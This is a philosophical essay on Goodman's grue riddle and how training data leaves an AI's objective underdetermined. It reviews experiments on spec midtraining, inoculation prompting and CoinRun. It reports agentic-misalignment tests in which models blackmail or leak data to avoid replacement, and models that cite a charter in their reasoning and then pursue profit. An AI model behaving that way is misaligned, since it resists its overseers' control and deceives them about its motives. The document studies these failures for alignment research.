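In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say which starting preferences are reasonable. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a certain future time $t$ and is green, or is not examined before $t$ and is blue. If every emerald examined so far is green, those observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined after $t$ will be blue. "Coin until 2030, then Wall" has the same structure.

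The definition of "grue" mentions a time, and Carnap argued in an early reply (1947) that such predicates are unfit for predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why this fails. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before $t$ if they are blue, and to all others if they are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen", so in their language the definition of "green" would mention a time.

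Goodman's own answer was that when two hypotheses with equally good records conflict, we should choose the one whose predicate is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in more predictions. "Green" is much better entrenched than "grue". Past uses of coextensive predicates count too, so the rule gives Coin no advantage over Coin-91.

Entrenchment describes how people choose predicates without showing that they choose well. Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that it might reflect only an accident of history. W. V. Quine tried to supply the missing justification from evolution, arguing that green things look alike to us because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. A network has no such ancestors, though the persistence of early preferences in Brown and Young's agents resembles entrenchment.

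### Simplicity and the choice of language

"Coin until 2030, then Wall" has a longer description than "Coin", so a preference for short descriptions favours Coin. Suppose a learner halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra binary digit in its shortest description. If the dated objective needs 30 more digits, the odds in favour of Coin are $2^{30}$ to one, or about a billion to one.

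A theorem that Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains gives some support to this preference. Let $\mathcal H$ be a finite class of hypotheses, and call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong in more than a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. A bad hypothesis survives $m$ random cases with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|\mathcal H|(1-\varepsilon)^m$. That is no more than $\delta$ if

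$$m\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|\mathcal H|}{\delta}.$$

There are about a million descriptions of 20 binary digits. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.01, 1,847 levels are enough. With 99% confidence, any 20-digit objective that fits all of them agrees with the intended one in at least 99% of further levels. Longer descriptions make the class larger, so the same guarantee requires more levels.

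Wall would pass this test perfectly, because it always agrees with Coin in ordinary levels. The theorem assumes that later cases come from the same source as the training cases, which Aaronson considers its most serious drawback.

Simplicity also depends on the language of description. "All emeralds are grue" is the short hypothesis for a speaker who takes "grue" as a basic term. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, notes that any theory can be made short by introducing a new symbol $\Xi$ and writing the theory's entire content as $\Xi=0$.

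Aaronson replies that a change of vocabulary usually adds only a fixed amount to each description, because one can define "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen" once and then reuse the definition. The more complicated the learning problem, the less this amount matters. Aaronson grants that it could still matter for predicting the colour of emeralds, and for the same reason it could matter for objectives. Adding 40 bits to a description changes the odds by a factor of about a trillion. More data would normally outweigh this difference, but training data cannot when both objectives fit all of it.

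Scorzato replies that a theory has to state which quantities people can measure directly, and that two formulations are equivalent only if they predict the results with the same precision. Nobody can expect every measurement of $\Xi$ to yield a central value with an unbroken margin of error around it, although anyone can define $\Xi$. Scorzato argues that grue already fails this requirement at the switching time. If so, simplicity is no longer a matter of taste, because the formulations that make absurd theories short do not count.

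A network's language is less open to choice than a philosopher's, because the network's design, the form of its inputs, its starting weights and the training algorithm determine which rules it can easily learn. For example, a CoinRun agent that receives no information about the date cannot follow the dated objective at all. These facts settle which language to use when predicting what a network will learn, but they do not show that what is simple for the network is what its developers intended.

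### Natural properties

David Lewis, in *New Work* (1983), looked for the missing standard in the world instead of in language. He held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that we should compare the simplicity of theories once they are stated so that every basic term refers to a perfectly natural property. Green is more natural than grue, although neither is perfectly natural.

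Lewis also used naturalness to explain what people believe and want. Suppose that one account of a person's beliefs and values fits everything the person would do. We can then pick two possible worlds in which the person would have the same evidence and act the same way, and swap the probabilities and values that the account assigns to those worlds. The new account fits the behaviour just as well, even if it implies that the person wants terrible things to happen wherever nobody is looking. Lewis rules it out by presuming that beliefs and desires have natural contents. On this presumption, we should take people to want a long life, rather than to want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

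Adding is a better interpretation than quadding for the same reason, since quadding is "worse by a disjunction". People can intend to quadd, but addition is the default interpretation unless they say or think something that makes it a poor fit.

Philosophers developed these ideas into reference magnetism, the theory that the right interpretation of a language is the one that best combines fit with how speakers use sentences and naturalness in what the words stand for. In *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, Sud argues that natural predicates can rule out deviant interpretations only if some meanings for logical words such as "everything" are also more natural than others. Sud also reports Wolfgang Schwarz's argument that Lewis never held the theory and offered it only to people who shared certain assumptions of Hilary Putnam's.

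In *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories*, Kawczyński (2026) accepts that magnetism removes the indeterminacy but finds its central notion too vague. The paper reviews other philosophers' objections, including Scott Soames's charge that magnetism is circular because it holds that natural properties attract reference, yet identifies them as natural by the fact that they attract it. Kawczyński prefers Ruth Millikan's account, which grounds meaning in evolutionary history.

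Even if naturalness is objective, it is a standard for interpreting agents and does not influence how they develop. Lewis insists that the presumption is not a psychological finding about what people tend to want. If a network heads for the wall from 2030 on, Coin fits its behaviour badly, however natural Coin is. Naturalness also gives little reason to prefer Coin to Wall, since touching a wall is no more disjunctive than touching a coin.

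### Cases that identify an objective

How much of the choice is left to a learner's bias depends on which objectives the learner considers. Suppose it considers only four: Coin, Wall, touching both and touching either. The table shows which outcomes each one rewards.

| Objective | Coin only | Wall only | Coin and wall | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | yes | no | yes | no |
| Wall | no | yes | yes | no |
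| Both | no | no | yes | no |
| Either | yes | yes | yes | no |

Ordinary levels produce only the outcomes in the last two columns, where all four rows agree, so a hundred thousand of them eliminate none of the candidates. A reward for the coin without the wall and no reward for the wall without the coin together identify Coin, but either case alone would leave two candidates.

A teaching set for a hypothesis is a set of labelled cases that fits that hypothesis and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the number of cases needed to teach the hardest hypothesis. Here it is two, because each of the four objectives gives a different pair of verdicts on the same two cases.

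If the list also includes "Coin until 2030, then Wall", no set of cases from before 2030 can be a teaching set for Coin, because the two objectives agree on all of them. A single case from 2030 would be enough to tell them apart. If the agent learns the date only from a clock on the screen, developers can set the clock forward and stage that case today. Otherwise they have to wait, or rely on the learner to favour Coin. Leaving the dated objective off the list is also a prior assumption, and an extreme one, because it gives that objective a probability of zero.

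### Learning in the limit

Formal learning theory studies which methods settle on the right answer if the learner waits long enough, whatever that answer is, and even if nobody can tell when a method has done so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, revised June 2026) applies this test to emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or they are all grue, with a switching time that could be any time. One method predicts green until a blue emerald turns up, then adopts the grue hypothesis with that switching time. It ends up right in every case. Another method, which always predicts that the switch is about to happen, never reaches the truth if all emeralds are green.

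This argument does not rely on grue being complicated or unnatural, and speakers of the grue language would have to accept it. But it depends on which possibilities are open. If 2030 is the only possible switching date, a learner can start with the dated objective and change to Coin if a coin is rewarded in 2030. That learner also ends up right in every case, so the test no longer favours starting with Coin. *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* therefore adds efficiency criteria and finds that efficient methods predict green in several versions of the riddle. According to the Encyclopedia, the analysis favours grue in other versions.

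In 1967 Mark Gold studied a harder problem, in which a learner sees sentences of an unknown language one after another and never hears that a string is not a sentence. The learner identifies the language in the limit if its guesses eventually settle on the right one. The danger is guessing too large a language, because no further sentence will then expose the mistake. In 1980 Dana Angluin found the condition that avoids this. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) states it in terms of tell-tale sets. A tell-tale set for a language $L$ is a set $T_L$ of its sentences such that, for every language $L'$ in the collection,

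$$T_L\subseteq L'\subseteq L \quad\text{implies}\quad L'=L.$$

Languages in a collection are identifiable in the limit if each has a finite tell-tale set and, as *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) adds, the learner has a way to find these sets.

We can treat the four objectives as languages whose sentences are the outcomes they reward. Suppose the learner sees only rewarded outcomes. A reward for the coin without the wall is a tell-tale set for "Coin". "Either" also fits that reward, but "Coin" is smaller, so the learner can safely guess "Coin" until a reward for the wall alone proves that guess too small. The tell-tale set for "Either" must include a reward for the coin alone and a reward for the wall alone. "Both" needs no examples, since it is the smallest of the four and the learner can start with it.

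In some collections, not every objective has such a set. One example, with the levels numbered, contains "the coin in every level" and, for each $n$, "the coin in the first $n$ levels only". Any finite list of rewarded levels fits both the unlimited objective and a limited one with a large enough $n$, so the unlimited objective has no finite tell-tale set. Reinforcement learning is easier in this respect, because a learner can guess the unlimited objective and keep that guess until a coin earns nothing.

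Other goals are easier to reach than full identification. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) explains that identification is possible only for highly restricted families of languages, while generation is possible for every countable family. A generator has to produce new sentences of the language, but it doesn't have to settle which language it is. Similarly, an agent can sometimes satisfy every candidate objective without settling which is right. If it touches the wall and then the coin, it satisfies all four objectives in the table. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes recent work by Charikar and colleagues in which the learner names a short list of candidates and succeeds if the right one is on it. Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun algorithm also ended with a short list.

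### Whether this answers Kripke

Barman and colleagues argue that learning in the limit does not answer Kripke's sceptic. A learner can settle a universal claim, such as "all emeralds are green", with at most one change of mind, by accepting it until a counterexample appears. But this works only if words keep the same meaning as examples accumulate, which the sceptic disputes. If the speaker's word "green" has meant grue all along, a blue emerald after $t$ is not a counterexample.

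The objection succeeds against anyone who uses the theory to show that a speaker's words have a definite meaning. The theorems assume a collection of definite hypotheses, so they cannot also explain what makes a hypothesis definite. Predicting the outcome of training doesn't require that explanation. Developers can describe Coin and the dated objective in their own words, as functions from levels to verdicts. They can then ask which of the two an agent's behaviour will come to match, without having to determine what the agent means.

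Barman and colleagues also cite a formal result that a model cannot learn universal claims with a single change of mind if its training makes all continuations outside the trained range about equally probable. Such a model has no useful bias. Their addition tests suggest that real networks do not have to meet this condition.

### What networks favour

Three of those tests trained small language models on sums of numbers with up to six digits. Some models read and wrote numbers as ordinary text. Others had a number interface, which split each number into columns of digits and used a separate component to produce the answer from the last digit to the first.

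| Model | Numbers as | Up to 6 digits | 7 or 8 digits | 9 or 10 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | text | 30.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GPT-2 small | columns | 99.50% | 58.34% | 1.36% |
| OPT-125M | text | 36.42% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OPT-125M | columns | 100.00% | 58.96% | 1.47% |
| SmolLM-135M | text | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0.00% |
| SmolLM-135M | columns | 99.30% | 59.27% | 1.47% |

SmolLM-135M gives the fairest comparison, because both versions learned the training sums well. They still extended them very differently. The three models with columns, however, scored almost the same at every length, although they had little in common as text models. The shared interface seems to have mattered more than what each model had learned before, though it may also have imposed a common limit.

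On sums slightly longer than those in training, Qwen3-0.6B did about equally well with numerical features and with position labels for the digits, but on the longest sums it did much better with the position labels. Good results just outside the training range therefore did not show which bias would work on the longest sums.

These experiments measure how far a rule extends, but they do not give the network two complete rules to choose between. The tests of objectives by Brown and Young and by Mishra and colleagues come closer to offering that choice. They showed clear biases, which varied with the model and the task.

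### Reliable biases and intended objectives

A bias can be consistent across many networks and still differ from ours. Buckner discusses images altered to fool image classifiers. In a well-known example, a change too small for people to see led a network to label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Images made to fool one network often fooled others with different designs and training data, and even produced the same wrong labels, though researchers had first taken such errors for quirks of individual networks.

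In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues found that altered images fool networks because the networks use features that predict the labels but that people cannot perceive. Networks trained only on altered images classified ordinary images well. When the researchers removed these features from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. Quine trusted our sense of similarity because it helped our ancestors survive, but that reason does not extend to a network that sorts images by such features.

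Developers have some grounds for optimism, because they choose designs that perform well. If a design extended rules in absurd ways, it would fail their tests and they would discard it. This selects for biases that match human intentions, but only in the kinds of cases that people test.

The effect of a bias towards simple rules also depends on the kind of rival. The bias counts strongly against "Coin until 2030, then Wall", which contains everything in Coin and more. It does not count against Wall, and "move right" may be simpler than both Coin and Wall, because an agent can follow it without recognizing a coin or a wall. A preference for simplicity could therefore just as easily have caused the failure in CoinRun as prevented it.

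Showing that a bias favours the intended objective requires testing the particular kind of model in cases where the candidate objectives conflict. Developers can also try to change the bias, for instance by training a model on documents about how it should behave. Brown and Young's preference scores show that measuring a bias can help predict choices, but they did so only among the same kinds of coloured shapes. Using such scores to predict choices in unfamiliar settings requires assuming that the agents' preferences stay the same there, and the measurements are equally consistent with a grue-like preference that changes there.

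## Training on descriptions and reasons as well as cases

One sentence can specify an objective's whole intension, whereas a set of training levels shows only what the objective requires in those levels. A person told to "touch the coin, wherever it is" knows what to do in every level, including levels nobody has built. A CoinRun agent cannot read, but language models learn from text before they learn from demonstrations or rewards, so their developers can include a description of the intended objective, and the reasons for it, in the training text. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model then pursues that objective.

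### One set of cheese preferences, two values

Developers first pretrain language models to predict very large amounts of text, and later fine-tune them on examples of good behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between the two, in which the model learns to predict synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, the developer's description of how it should behave.

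Two specs explained the same preferences among cheeses, one by a concern for affordability and the other by a fondness for American culture. One copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B was trained on documents about the first spec, and another copy on documents about the second. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same chat transcripts, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The transcripts were consistent with either value, and also with an assistant that had no values beyond its taste in cheese.

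The two copies generalized differently. The copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, which the cheese transcripts did not cover. The copy trained on the America documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese transcripts showed the values less strongly.

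Bayes' rule suggests how the documents and transcripts could work together. After training on the documents, a learner might think it 10% likely that the assistant values affordability. It has also learned from them that an assistant with this value picks cream cheese 90% of the time, while any other assistant picks it half the time. Five transcripts in which the assistant picks cream cheese would raise the probability that it values affordability to 68%, and ten would raise it to 98%. If the documents had not connected cheese with affordability, the picks would be equally likely under both hypotheses, and the probability would stay at 10%.

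So it should matter whether the documents attribute the behaviour to the value. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), Li and colleagues found that later fine-tuning generalizes better when the documents explicitly link concrete behaviours to the value behind them.

The documents might also work without any help from the cheese. Reading a great deal about an assistant that loves America could make a model more pro-American whatever it learns next. To separate this spillover from an effect on what the transcripts teach, Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, as closely as the released materials allowed. Let $T$ be how strongly a model expresses the value, with the first sign showing whether it had the documents and the second whether it had the cheese transcripts. They calculated

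$$(T_{++}-T_{+-})-(T_{-+}-T_{--}),$$

which is the effect of the transcripts on a model that had the documents, minus their effect on a model that did not. A positive result means that the documents changed what the transcripts taught.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 (marginal) |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
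| Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama, the family in the original experiment, showed the effect for America but not for affordability. However, OLMo was more pro-American after the America documents alone than after the documents and the cheese transcripts, so its figure can be positive only because the transcripts lowered pro-American answers even more in the model without documents. Each condition had only one training run. The cheese experiment shows that documents can change what models learn from demonstrations, but the effect was small and unreliable across these models.

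### An instruction that changes the lesson

A single sentence in the prompt can have a similar influence. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated requests in Spanish and in capitals too. When they instead trained on the same answers with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every question, then removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. After training with an instruction about capitals, the model answered in ordinary lower-case Spanish.

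Two candidate objectives are "answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when told to". The examples fit only the first unless the instruction to answer in Spanish is added, which makes them fit both. This ambiguity is useful because GPT-4.1 already answered in Spanish when told to before fine-tuning, and that existing behaviour favours the second objective, which the developers want.

Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, behaves maliciously in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this malicious behavior in three settings, and the models still learned the narrow habit. In one setting, the examples expressed only odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

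The instruction's meaning matters. For insecure code, a prompt about a model whose code often has a subtle error was effective, but a closely matched prompt that didn't mention errors was not. The meaning can, however, come from a learned association alone. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when its prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then used these prompts as inoculations. "You are Bob" worked about as well as the explicit instruction to speak Spanish, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect.

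### Explaining away

If the grass is wet and we learn that the sprinkler was on, we have less reason to think that it rained. Statisticians call this explaining away. Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works similarly, in that the instruction accounts for the malice in the examples, so the model need not become malicious to account for it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) expressed the idea as a formula in *Anatomy of Post-Training*.

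They start from a common form of training that maximizes reward but penalizes departures from the initial model. If $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the initial probability of answer $y$ to request $x$, the best policy under this scheme is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training thus multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Now let $s$ be an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. Training on the same answers with $s$ in the prompt leaves a residual reward of

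$$r_{\text{left}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x,s)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

apart from a term that is the same for every answer to $x$. In words, the reward left to learn from is the original reward minus $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more probable the instruction already makes the answer.

For example, if a model answers in Spanish one time in 100 and, independently, in capitals one time in 100, it does both one time in 10,000. Training has to multiply that probability by 10,000 to make the model do both every time. With an instruction that guarantees Spanish, the starting probability is one in 100, so training only has to make capitals 100 times more likely.

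The formula does not guarantee that the model will still answer in capitals once the instruction is removed, because "answer in capitals" and "answer in capitals when told to speak Spanish" fit the inoculated examples equally well. The instruction to speak Spanish weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1 but not in Qwen2.5-7B.

The calculation also assumes that the traits are independent. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and dashes. When they used inoculation and related methods to suppress one of these, the others usually changed too. Inoculation substantially reduced traits that they had planted in the data, such as a habit of bringing up goblins. It did not consistently help when they tried to restore refusals of harmful requests, and they dropped it from that experiment.

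The cheese documents, which describe a spec, encourage the model to extend the demonstrated behaviour to new cases because they attribute it to a lasting value of the assistant. An inoculation prompt has the opposite effect because its added instruction presents the behaviour as a response to a temporary request.

### Reasons for refusing to blackmail

The experiments with the most practical importance test for agentic misalignment. In these tests a model works as, for example, a company's email agent, learns that the company may replace it, and could prevent this by blackmail, leaking data or other harmful means. Li and colleagues wrote a spec on self-preservation that explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained models on documents about the spec, then fine-tuned them on single-turn chats that involved no tools and no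 opportunity for such actions. The table gives the share of tests in which the models took a harmful action.

| Model | Original | Demonstrations with written reasoning | Documents and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on documents alone produced much weaker results. The advantage over demonstrations shrank with more fine-tuning data. On Qwen3-32B both methods eventually approached zero, so a harder test would be needed to tell whether any difference remained.

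In related experiments reported in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to do something unethical in situations much like the tests. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant declined in both versions, so its verdicts on the training cases cannot explain the difference.

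The reasons may not explain all of the improvement either. Kutasov and colleagues had told the model that wrote the better answers to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, so the answers could differ in tone and caution as well as in argument. A second data set, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, is more persuasive. It brought the same improvement with 3 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the assistant was never in the position it faced in the tests. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it intends Claude to have. Without that step the rate was 19%.

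In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had not merely memorized it. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, adds that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 on has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. A perfect score can be misleading, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on situations like those in the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did in very different situations.

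### A complete rule in words

Baines and colleagues tested a description that, unlike a description of good character, leaves almost nothing to judgment. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages under a charter. A crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any speciality the voyage requires. Among qualified crews, the voyage goes to the one with the fewest voyages that year, and a series of tie-breakers ensures that exactly one crew is chosen. The charter never mentions price, whereas the rival objective is to hire the cheapest crew.

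Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and others on documents about clerks who maximize profit. Both collections followed the same plan for titles, formats and audiences, which a model wrote without seeing either rule. All models then trained on 8,192 demonstrations. In the basic version, the charter and profit favoured the same crew in every demonstration. In a second version, 164 demonstrations (2%) favoured the objective that the model's documents had not described. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, later followed the objective in its documents when the two objectives conflicted.

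| Objective in the documents | All demonstrations fit both | 2% favour the other objective |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The first column is the strongest evidence that descriptions can settle what ambiguous cases leave open. The second shows that 164 conflicting demonstrations out of 8,192 are enough to override those descriptions. Baines and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness, because real training data will contain some examples that conflict with the developers' intentions. But it is not unreasonable for a learner to switch, since the other 8,028 demonstrations do not favour either objective and the 164 all count against the one the documents described.

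The same happened to a lesser degree in the blackmail tests. When Baines and colleagues made 2% of the fine-tuning answers violate the spec, the rate for Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. When 20% of the answers violated the spec, the rate reached 67%, about the same as before any of this training, though models without the documents did worse at every percentage tested.

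Descriptions also transferred poorly to rules that no demonstration used. Every demonstration in this test followed the charter, but only five of its seven clauses decided any cases, and the other two appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly under those two clauses 53% of the time, against 19% for a model not trained on the documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced documents that showed clerks applying the two clauses with documents that only described the clauses. The charter's text specifies the whole function, since it assigns a crew in every case where one qualifies, but the models learned only part of it.

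Knowing the charter also did not ensure that a model would follow it. After the 2% of profit-seeking demonstrations, the model that had learned about the charter still recited and endorsed it in conversation about as much as before. Other models that were trained by reinforcement learning and allowed to reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter while narrowing down the crews, then hired the cheapest. Claude shows a milder gap of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked the model what Claude thinks and when they asked it what it thinks itself.

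### Whether a description needs interpreting

Documents are also training data, since a model trained on one predicts each next word and gets the word that actually follows as feedback. The two cheese models therefore had different training sets, so the experiment does not show that the same training can produce two objectives. A sceptic can also object that adding documents leaves the original problem in place, because the training record is larger but still finite.

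Whether the documents count as cases is partly a matter of definition. Neither valuing affordability nor valuing America determines which word should come next in a memo. If only choices between cheeses count as cases, the two objectives remain training-coextensive, and the documents belong with the learner's prior assumptions. If everything the model predicted counts, the training sets differ. Under either definition, developers chose between two broader values without changing any demonstrations.

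The deeper objection is that the learner has to interpret the description. It might take "affordable" to mean "cheap, for the goods mentioned in the documents, and expensive otherwise". A further document could define the word, but the learner would have to interpret that definition too. Kripke's sceptic makes the same point about explaining addition by counting.

Defenders of descriptions can reply that the documents only have to pick out a concept that the model already has from pretraining. The model met "affordable" in many texts about rent, cars and medicine, and a deviant reading would have to fit all of them. This reply would explain why documents and transcripts about cheese could affect choices among works of art. It may also explain a failure reported by Baines and colleagues, who invented a dialect of Python and described it in documents. Some of the dialect's rules contradict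 ordinary Python, and the models used the rules that appeared only in the documents less as fine-tuning went on.

Pretraining text is finite, so this reply does not refute Kripke's sceptic. It does reduce the practical problem, because people have used common words in far more situations than a developer could stage. The remaining disagreements about meaning are more ordinary. An October 2025 study, summarized on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, tested models from four companies on more than 300,000 queries and found thousands of direct contradictions or interpretive ambiguities in model specs. When two passages of a spec contradict each other, the spec has no single intension for training to convey.

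Li and colleagues trained models on a spec with five bare rules and found that the models sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. They then wrote two longer versions of the spec, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added about the same amount of text as more detailed rules.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
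|---|---|---|
| five rules | 20% | 6% |
| with more detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Both extensions helped, and the explanations helped more. Neither should have helped if every interpretation had remained equally open after each addition. A harmful action can be consistent with a literal reading of a rule, but explaining the rule's purpose makes that reading harder to defend.

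### Telling a value from an association

A model that picks cheap goods after training on the affordability documents may value affordability. It may instead have learned that cream cheese, supermarkets and plastic go together, and pick whatever resembles them. The interaction test of Baines and colleagues rules out simple spillover but not this second possibility, because training on cheese could also strengthen an association between cheese and cheap things.

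One way to separate the two is to break the usual link between price and appearance. If a hand-carved lamp costs $10 and a plastic one costs $200, a model that values affordability should choose the carved lamp, while a model that relies on resemblance should choose the plastic one. The two values in the cheese experiment need a similar test, such as a choice between a cheap imported bicycle and an expensive American one. Li and colleagues tested affordability on consumer choices and the arts, and American values on political opinions, so their reported results do not include such conflicts.

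The documents can vary too. One set might describe an assistant that likes cream cheese because it is affordable. Another might mention cream cheese and affordability as often as the first but give an unrelated reason for the preference, such as texture. If both sets had the same effect, the stated reason would make no difference. Such a test should avoid negated sentences like "price has nothing to do with it", because Baines and colleagues note that other researchers have found that models can learn documents with negations imperfectly.

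Kutasov and colleagues used some documents claiming that AI systems which follow the constitution in one respect also follow it in others, to create a web of correlations. These were less effective than documents that imitated ordinary pretraining text or discussed the constitution freely. This result counts somewhat against a purely associative account, although the documents also differed in format and variety.

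Another way to distinguish motives that otherwise lead to the same behaviour is to change what the model believes. If it learns from a news report that a formerly cheap material has become a luxury, a model that cares about affordability should change its choices, while one that relies on an old association should not. Baines and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that use implanted knowledge in this way.

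Their own trading experiments also raised the price of following the charter. After demonstrations that fitted both objectives, the model with charter documents chose the charter's crew at about the same rate however much more it cost. After the 2% of profit-seeking demonstrations, it still sometimes chose that crew when the extra cost was small, but much less often as the cost rose. A model that weighed the charter against the price would behave this way, and neither "follow the charter" nor "maximize profit" describes it correctly.

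## Logics that separate objectives equivalent in every possible case

A developer could describe an objective to a model as "touch the coin" (Coin) or as "touch the coin and, if 91 is prime, also the wall" (Coin-91). The second description takes some arithmetic to understand. But because 91 is not prime, Coin and Coin-91 give the same verdict in every possible level, so both descriptions have the same intension. Anyone who thinks they describe two objectives must hold that intensions are too coarse to tell objectives apart.

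Many philosophers think intensions are too coarse for beliefs, and some think the same of obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of someone who ought to call their sister. Anyone who calls their sister also calls her and is self-identical, but it sounds wrong to say this person ought to call her and be self-identical. If "ought" can separate contents that agree in every possible case, perhaps "pursues" can too. Logicians developed several ways to represent such differences for language, thought and metaphysics, so applying them to Coin and Coin-91 extends their use.

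### One content for both rules

In possible-world semantics, the content of a sentence is the set of possible worlds where it is true. Let $c$ stand for "the agent touches the coin", $w$ for "the agent touches the wall" and $p$ for "91 is prime". Let $|A|$ be the set of worlds where $A$ is true, and $W$ the set of all possible worlds. "And" corresponds to the overlap of two sets, "or" to their union, and "not" to everything in $W$ outside a set. If we read "if $p$, then $w$" as "not $p$, or $w$", the content of Coin-91 is

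$$|c|\cap\big((W\setminus|p|)\cup|w|\big)=|c|\cap(W\cup|w|)=|c|.$$

Since 91 is not prime in any possible world, $|p|$ is empty and the clause about the wall excludes nothing. What remains is the content of Coin. The same happens with a further rule, Coin-87: touch the coin and, if 87 is prime, also the wall. (87 = 3 × 29.)

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker accepts results of this kind. On his view, people who treat two necessarily equivalent sentences differently have failed to see which proposition one of them expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this explanation implausible for a mathematician who wonders whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, since that person understands every word. Similarly, someone who thinks 91 is prime may know what "91" and "prime" mean but never have tried dividing 91 by 7.

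### Carnap's stricter relation

Carnap noticed that a sentence such as "John believes that it is raining now" is neither extensional nor intensional. Replacing the part about rain with an L-equivalent sentence can make the whole sentence false. His remedy was to compare how expressions are built as well as where they are true. The logician Alonzo Church restated Carnap's relation for expressions of a single language. According to Church (1954), in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, two expressions are intensionally isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by steps of these kinds:

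1. renaming a bound variable (such as the $x$ in "for every $x$");
2. replacing a name with an L-equivalent name;
3. replacing a predicate symbol with an L-equivalent predicate symbol.

None of these steps adds or removes a clause, so no series of them leads from Coin to Coin-91.

Church found that the test fails when a complicated idea has a one-word name. Let $P$ be true of a positive integer $n$ if $n$ is less than 3, and let $Q$ be true of $n$ if $x^n+y^n=z^n$ for some positive integers $x$, $y$ and $z$. By Fermat's Last Theorem, $P$ and $Q$ are true of the same numbers, 1 and 2. If a language treats both as primitive symbols, the third kind of step lets us swap them. But a person could believe that some number satisfies $Q$ and not $P$ without believing that some number satisfies $P$ and not $P$.

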